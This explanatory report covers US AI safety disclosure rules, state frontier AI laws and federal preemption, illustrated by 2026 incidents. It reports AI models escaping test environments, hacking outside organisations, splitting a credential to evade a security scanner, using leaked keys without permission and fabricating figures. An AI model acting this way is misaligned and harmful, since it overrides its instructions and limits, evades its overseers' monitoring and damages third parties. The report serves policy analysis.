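Other governments are developing their own rules. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists voluntary guidance for buyers and suppliers that the United Kingdom published on October 8, 2024, and describes an initiative in New Zealand. The European Commission proposed binding requirements in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. ChinaTalk recommends that the United States raise screening in its AI talks with China, arguing that it would put little burden on AI developers in either country and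 that compliance would be fairly easy to verify.

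## What must developers tell the government and the public?

Federal law requires AI developers to disclose very little. As of early December 2026, they have no general duty to publish a safety framework, release test results or report a safety incident. No federal statute specifically protects employees who warn outsiders about a danger when no law has been broken.

Laws that aren't specific to AI require some disclosure. For example, a listed company must tell investors about a serious attack on its own systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic must answer the Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas. California, New York and Illinois have also passed frontier safety laws that require disclosure. Otherwise, developers decide what to reveal, and the public learns what they withhold only if a victim, a researcher or a journalist finds it.

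### What developers publish by choice

Developers publish a good deal about their policies and test results but much less about safety incidents and how their own staff use unreleased models.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish safety frameworks. OpenAI also summarised its framework in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which it submitted to a voluntary reporting scheme hosted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Outsiders can use these documents to hold a company to its commitments, but the company can rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its threshold for new biological weapons.

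Developers usually report test results in a system card. Some recent cards are frank, such as the one in which Anthropic admitted its doubts about Claude Mythos 5's biological capabilities. But developers choose the tests and the level of detail. They also normally publish the card when they release the model, so a model kept inside the company may never have one.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) gives a rare account of a developer's internal use of an unreleased model, one that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its closed environment and then posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In another case, it split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise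 it.

OpenAI paused internal access, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. The public learned of this several weeks after the model was back in use, too late for outside experts to comment on whether the fixes were good enough.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose. The 13 companies in the December 2025 edition averaged 40 out of 100, significantly less than the year before, according to Stanford Report's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 and both xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney 14. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, notes that the two lowest scorers shared nothing about their training data, their models'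 risks or their efforts to reduce those risks, and concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company cares about it. The 81-point gap between IBM and xAI, two American companies under the same federal law, supports this.

The index also covers subjects such as environmental impact, so IBM's high score does not mean that the company tests most thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains that seven companies submitted reports on their own models and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The models assessed, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, are now old.

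### How long the incidents of 2026 took to come out

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' systems. The table shows when each developer found out and whom it told.

| Incident | Event | Developer learned of it | Victim or government learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | Late September |
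| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July, by the 16th | By July 21 | Hugging Face noticed by itself | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Anthropic models in three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
| Google's Gemini in three companies | May | Late July | Google has not given a date | September 18 |

The Medicare case is the best documented, because an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from them. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

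Prime Minister Anthony Albanese counted 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's email to the government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That count starts from the American date; it was already June 19 in Australia, so the delay there was 83 days. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 55 of the 84 days. After recording the incident internally, it waited at least 29 days to email the government.

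A law that required a report within 15 days of discovery would have moved the email up to about August 27, still 70 days after the breach. To shorten the delay much further, OpenAI would have had to discover the breach sooner, which it did only through a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. A reporting deadline may therefore do little unless developers must also monitor their models.

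The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for public tips that staff checked once a day. Officials took the portal offline on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard on September 19. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so OpenAI was only partly responsible for the public's wait after September 10.

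Anthropic moved much faster once it began checking its own tests, which it did in response to OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs. Anthropic says it began on July 23, identified all three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on July 27. It published its findings six days after discovering the incidents.

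But the earliest case dated from April and had gone unnoticed for roughly three to four months. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognising that the system was real, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. Two of the victims had not noticed anything and might never have found out if Anthropic had not looked.

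Google learned in late July that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google told the companies and federal authorities, but went public only after The Wall Street Journal asked questions. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* dates the confirmation to Friday, September 18, seven or eight weeks after Google found out. Google argued that it did not need to disclose the incident because the model did no damage and stopped when it identified its mistake. Critics were more concerned that the closed environment had failed at all. Without a reporting rule, Google could decide for itself whether to disclose the incident.

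Hugging Face announced its breach before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The public heard about the breach relatively quickly because the victim had noticed it.

These delays show that victims could not count on prompt notice from developers. Earlier notice would have let victims repair their systems sooner, though it might not have prevented harm. The table leaves out incidents that nobody found or disclosed, so it does not show how common such incidents are.

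### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

OpenAI set its own disclosure rules after outsiders exposed an incident. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company said it had not considered the posts a security incident and that they resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

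On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals or instructions. Any employee can flag an incident, and the safety teams decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

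OpenAI has set no timetable for cases that affect third parties, such as the Medicare breach. Its firmest deadlines therefore apply to incidents that hurt nobody outside the company. Giving a victim time to repair its systems is a reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the victim.

OpenAI released six incident reports with the framework. The oldest incident dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the release. In another incident, a model searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission to look for a company's earnings. It could not get the figures, so it made them up. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI as admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often saved findings for a system card.

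OpenAI also said that no industry-wide standard specifies which misalignment developers should disclose, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious breaches and harm, but acknowledges that the wiki posts fit none of the code's categories cleanly. A rule limited to breaches and measurable harm would miss early warnings like these posts, but extending it to every odd output would leave officials with too many trivial reports.

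### Incidents that begin inside a test

A law written for products that customers already use can also miss a serious incident. Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, but only those that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it.

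Red-teamers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, perhaps thousands of times per model, and a company that had to report every instance might test less. Excluding tests therefore makes sense, but only while their effects stay inside the test. The three Anthropic incidents and the Gemini break-ins also began in evaluations, and in each the model reached a real organisation's systems.

The exclusion could also depend on how a company describes its work. OpenAI called the Medicare episode an "internal evaluation", while Albanese described a research team using a model to study spending on medicine. Congress could avoid this dispute, and make every incident in the table count, by ending the exclusion as soon as a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the test, whether or not the developer has released the model.

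### Confidential reports

Public reports can cause harm. The Medicare portal stayed online until September 15, so OpenAI would have shown attackers a way in if it had announced the weakness when it emailed the agency. A detailed account of how a model got past a scanner could help someone else do the same, and full results from biological tests could show which dangerous questions a model answers well.

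Companies also have trade secrets to protect. The results that OpenAI's model posted on GitHub included a new method for a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. An incident report could leave out a method like this and still explain how the model escaped.

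Publicity may also be worst for the companies that check most thoroughly for incidents. Anthropic found about one incident for every 47,000 runs it reviewed and got headlines about hacking three organisations, while a developer that never checked its records would have had nothing to announce.

Developers could address most of these concerns by reporting to the government in confidence, as under the European code, where reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities rather than the public. Officials could then help victims and look for a common cause. Irregular, an outside testing firm, was involved in the evaluations behind similar breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so an agency that learned of one breach could have warned the firm's other clients.

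Confidential reporting can keep warnings from other developers, however. Anthropic checked its records because it had read OpenAI's public announcement. If OpenAI had told only the government, Anthropic's victims would have depended on officials to pass the warning on. Officials may also prefer silence, as some did in Australia. Congress could require private notice to victims and the government within days, followed by a public summary once the victims have fixed the weakness.

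The Super Intelligence Force plans to set up a channel for early warnings, but no federal law requires developers to use it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have signalled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. From January, Democrats' committees can subpoena records, though they will usually need to know what to ask for.

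### Employees who want to speak

Employees could inform the government and the public about AI risks. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the barriers to speaking out. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

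Suppose an engineer discovers that a model broke into another company's computer systems during a test, and her manager decides to tell nobody. If the manager lied to investors about it, securities law may protect her when she reports the lie. If the company has only stayed silent, she may have no violation to report, and the company could fire her for breaking her confidentiality agreement if she discloses the incident.

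The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change this. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation if they reasonably believed they were reporting one of the following, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026):

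- a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology;
- a violation of federal law related to AI;
- a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger that AI may pose to the public.

The last category would give the engineer a much better claim, because she could report a danger without proving that it was illegal. She might still struggle to prove that she was fired for reporting it. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said her objections were not the reason and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

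In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending in November, and the House version has not had a committee vote. Both will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress acts first.

According to Sanger, the companies that signed the White House Accord committed to embedding outside experts who can blow the whistle, but the Accord creates no legal protection for those experts or for employees.

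Whistleblower protection would have been most useful in the weeks when OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach but the Australian government did not. It could not have helped between April and July, because nobody at Anthropic had noticed that its models were breaking into real companies.

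## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes the largest AI developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's law and parts of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois will require an annual outside audit from 2028. None of the three laws sets a test that a model has to pass before release.

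California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a less strict bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). After the veto, he convened a working group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put those recommendations into law.

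Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers. She signed the amendment, which replaced the act's main provisions, on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (the law firm Wiley, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

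### Which developers and dangers the laws cover

The main definitions are worded almost identically in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (the Assembly version of the amendment) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Each law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

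The count includes any later training by the developer, which the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule had left unclear. For example, a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the first training run and 2 × 10^25 in later training has a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Most biological design tools fall outside the laws because they use too little computation and because the laws cover only models that learn from broad data and can adapt to many tasks.

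Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. xAI, for example, would have to count the revenue of its parent company, SpaceX. A start-up that trained a frontier model but had revenue of only $100 million would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses. It would not need a safety framework or be subject to the main penalties in any of the three laws.

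The laws concern catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a biological weapon, or a chemical, nuclear or radiological one;
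- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form outside an AI model, much like the idea of uplift. Under these laws, a chatbot creates no catastrophic risk by repeating a passage from a virology textbook, but it might by working out why someone's attempt to grow a dangerous virus failed, if its help was as good as an expert's. The laws require the developer to explain how it assesses and reduces the risk of such answers, but they do not prohibit the answers themselves.

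### What large developers have to publish

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and its justification. A company that relaxed its threshold for biological weapons would have to give its reasons in public, but no official could veto the change.

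SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The developer can do this in a system card, where OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing much of this information voluntarily. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework.

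Large developers must also tell the state about models they have not released. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This gives officials some information about internal use, on which developers publish very little, but the law requires summaries only of assessments that the company has made.

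New York and Illinois copied these duties with small changes. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how the company "approaches" each one. Illinois requires the summaries of test results to be machine-readable. It does not require a framework until 2028, but its duty to publish a report with each new model has no such delay. In 2027, Illinois therefore appears to require companies to summarize tests done under a framework that it does not yet require them to have. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

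### Describing tests, running them and passing them

All three laws require large developers to describe their testing. They require the testing itself only indirectly, by making each company comply with its own framework. If a company commits in its framework to testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, it breaks the law by skipping the test. A company that commits only to occasional tests has to run only those. None of the three laws specifies which dangerous capabilities a developer must measure, which method it must use, or who must do the testing.

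No state requires a model to pass a safety test. If a developer found that its new model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon, it could publish a summary of that finding and release the model the same day without breaking SB 53, unless its framework had committed it to add safeguards or wait. If it released the model in breach of the framework, it would risk a penalty afterwards. None of the three acts lets any official order a developer to hold back a dangerous model. An attorney general might seek a court order under a general law against unlawful business practices, but the outcome would be uncertain.

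New York came closest to requiring models to pass a safety test. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the RAISE bill of June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model if they themselves determined that it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The amended act contains no such ban.

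From January 1, 2027, a large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running the state's law. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. It contains nothing about the model's safety, and neither act lets officials reject the statement because a model is dangerous. A developer that never filed would face a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the money it owed.

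### Reportable incidents and employees who report them

The three laws also share a definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
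- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

The first category covers only incidents that cause physical injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft under that category, even though the thieves could then remove the model's biological safeguards.

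California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York also mentions 72 hours from a determination that one has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that developers can amend a New York report if they learn more, so they do not need to finish an investigation before filing.

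California and Illinois protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the state's frontier AI law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. They can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

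An engineer who discovers that her company is hiding a model's break-in would have this protection only if her job included managing such risks. She would also need reasonable cause to believe either that the company had violated the law, for example by hiding an incident it had to report, or that its activities posed a danger of that kind. Other employees in California can still report violations of SB 53 under the state's general whistleblower law. Neither SB 53 nor SB 315 protects someone who goes to a journalist.

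California's protections against retaliation are the most detailed. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also make the company pay her legal fees. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's labour law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

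| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
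| Specific whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Filing needed to operate | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
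| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| First official summary of incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

Of the three states' laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore had no duty to report the breach to New York or Illinois. SB 53 covers unreleased models, and OpenAI's leading models very probably exceed its compute threshold. It is less clear whether the breach was a critical safety incident under SB 53.

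The two categories that require death or bodily injury do not fit, because the breach has no known physical victims. The category for catastrophic risk fits only in part. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. SB 53's phrase "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" could be read to include smaller harm from the same kind of attack, but that reading looks weak because the law defines catastrophic risk by the size of the disaster.

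The breach might still qualify as deception if the agents disguised their activity so that OpenAI's monitoring would miss it, but an agent that escapes through a software flaw has not necessarily deceived anyone. The exclusion for tests would probably not help OpenAI, because it was testing the agents' hacking ability rather than trying to get them to deceive their developer. The state would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and an unsupervised attack on a real company would support that claim.

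On the public facts, SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report the incident. If the deception category did apply, OpenAI had to report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. It had identified its role by July 21, when it announced it publicly, so the report would have been due by August 5 at the latest. The announcement would not have replaced the report. The 24-hour rule would have applied only if the incident posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

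If the New York and Illinois laws had been in force, the deadline would have been about July 24. OpenAI would have reported to the New York office and both Illinois recipients, though the same doubt about deception would have applied. None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face. Hugging Face could have filed its own report, because the states' reporting systems are also open to the public.

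SB 53 could also apply to the breach through OpenAI's framework, which must explain how the company manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. If OpenAI had promised particular controls and failed to use them, California's attorney general could seek a penalty whether or not the breach counted as a critical safety incident. The state would have to prove which promise OpenAI broke, so a vaguely worded framework would make the case much harder.

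### California's optional verifiers and Illinois's compulsory audits

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills about outside checks on AI. One of them, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organizations", auditors the state recognises as experts in assessing the risks of AI models. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for designating them, according to a copy of the enacted text on a legislation-tracking site (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

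An organisation that wants the designation must tell the agency which benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency will consider the organisation's technical expertise and its independence from the companies it assesses. A designated verifier can charge those companies market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result. It must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

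SB 813 does not require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating a model. A developer might still choose an audit because, if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) summarises a version from March 2026 that would have required auditors to enrol, follow industry standards and avoid conflicts of interest, and would have had the Government Operations Agency handle reports of misconduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the enacted bill's title refers to "registration" instead of enrolment, so auditors' final duties may differ. Neither CIO Dive's description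 nor AGORA's summary mentions a duty on developers to hire an auditor, and SB 53 does not require an audit.

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

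The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

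The publication duty makes these audits more useful to the public than those in the White House Accord, whose signatories did not promise to publish anything. But Illinois auditors check only whether the company follows the law's disclosure rules and its own framework. Like auditors under the Accord, they do not judge whether the company promised enough.

Independence may also be hard to achieve. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The investigation was not an audit under either state's law, and Illinois would probably treat such credits as permitted payment. But it shows how expensive a thorough investigation can be, and why an outside investigator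 might need the developer's help.

### Enforcement so far

New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January 2027 at the earliest. It is unclear how far California has enforced SB 53 in its first 11 months. The attorney general must sue to collect a penalty, and the lawsuit would normally be public. But incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot use a records request to find out whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach.

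From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish annual reports with anonymised totals, which will be the first official figures. The attorney general will publish similar information about employees' reports. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions, including the compute threshold.

Anyone can check whether a company has published its frameworks and model reports, but checking whether it does what they describe is much harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" of the attorney general. SB 53 provides for no routine inspections, which supports the criticism.

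Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive frontier safety law when Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That count dates from July 2026 and could well grow in 2027. Lau and colleagues report that the November elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments, and that states may act faster than Congress.

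### Whether the laws are too weak or too many

Critics who think the laws are too weak can point to the penalties. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a far smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. New York's original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendment cut both maximums by 90%.

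A deeper weakness is that the laws enforce promises that companies write for themselves. The attorney general can enforce a commitment to detailed biological tests much more easily than a commitment to "appropriate" tests, so the laws may encourage companies to promise less. Public criticism of a vague framework could discourage this, but probably not at a company that already discloses little and has faced no obvious consequences.

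California's legislators explained in SB 53 why they chose a modest law. They found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. They wanted to correct this without burdening smaller companies, and they accepted that more legislation might become necessary. The best tests also change every few months, which is a good reason to require disclosure rather than list particular benchmarks in a statute. None of the three states requires each developer to test for biological risk by some credible method, and the pace of change is a weaker argument against that requirement.

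Other critics object to multiple state laws on the same subject. Levi and colleagues describe Illinois's act as part of an emerging patchwork. TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

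The states' rules create some duplicate work, but it is limited for now. After an incident in 2027, a developer might have to notify four offices in three states. Because the states use the same definition of an incident and request nearly the same details, the developer could meet every ordinary deadline by sending each office much the same report within 72 hours. New York also narrowed its definition of a large developer to match California's, which Morrison Foerster expects could make compliance in several states easier (*New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The Illinois audit will add a larger cost, but no other state yet requires a second audit with different rules.

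Pritzker responded to the objection by saying that Congress should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard, though developers would still have to send New York copies of the reports. In Illinois, an equivalent federal standard would satisfy the whole act, but only if it also required independent audits. A federal law that required incident reports but not audits would therefore leave the Illinois audit duty in place, unless Congress also overrode state law.

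## Can the federal government set state AI laws aside?

Congress could override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but as of early December 2026 it has not. President Trump has been trying to weaken state AI laws through an executive order since December 2025. No court has suspended any of the three laws, and the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over them.

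### How a state law can lose its force

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. The surest form is a statute in which Congress expressly forbids states to regulate a subject.

A court can also set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. For example, if Congress required developers to keep safety incidents secret, a California law requiring them to publish the same incidents would be invalid. But Congress has passed no frontier AI statute, so the three state laws have little to conflict with.

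Challengers can instead argue that a state law violates the Constitution. The commerce clause lets Congress regulate trade between states, and courts read it as also barring states from discriminating against outside businesses or burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that AI proposals in California and New York risk violating these limits. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Even the International Center for Law & Economics, which wants the Justice Department to challenge state laws that harm other states, accepts that recent rulings have significantly weakened the argument.

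The First Amendment is probably a greater threat to laws that require disclosure. Courts usually let a state make businesses disclose plain facts about their products, but they are stricter when a state makes a company express a view on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech. An AI developer could argue that its assessment of catastrophic risk is also an opinion, and the state could answer that test results and safety procedures are facts. Confidential incident reports seem easier to defend than published safety frameworks.

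The federal government can also offer states money on condition that they drop a law. A state that refuses keeps its law but loses the money. Congress has to state such conditions clearly, and agencies cannot add their own.

An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, because it instructs federal officials and does not bind states. The President can tell the Justice Department to sue, but a state law stays in force until a court grants an injunction, according to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*.

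### Two failed attempts in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senate supporters, led by the Republican Ted Cruz, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) describes the vote as a rejection of broad preemption. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once the moratorium was clearly going to lose. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, played a key role in defeating it, according to the Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

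By November, Republicans were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and failed again. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours preemption, told Roll Call that the main objection to the moratorium had been "you can't preempt something with nothing" (*What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard*, 2026).

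### The order of December 11, 2025

President Trump then turned to the executive branch. His Executive Order 14365, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), required the Attorney General to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. California's and New York's frontier laws could have ended up on the list, as Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) pointed out, but the President named only a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems.

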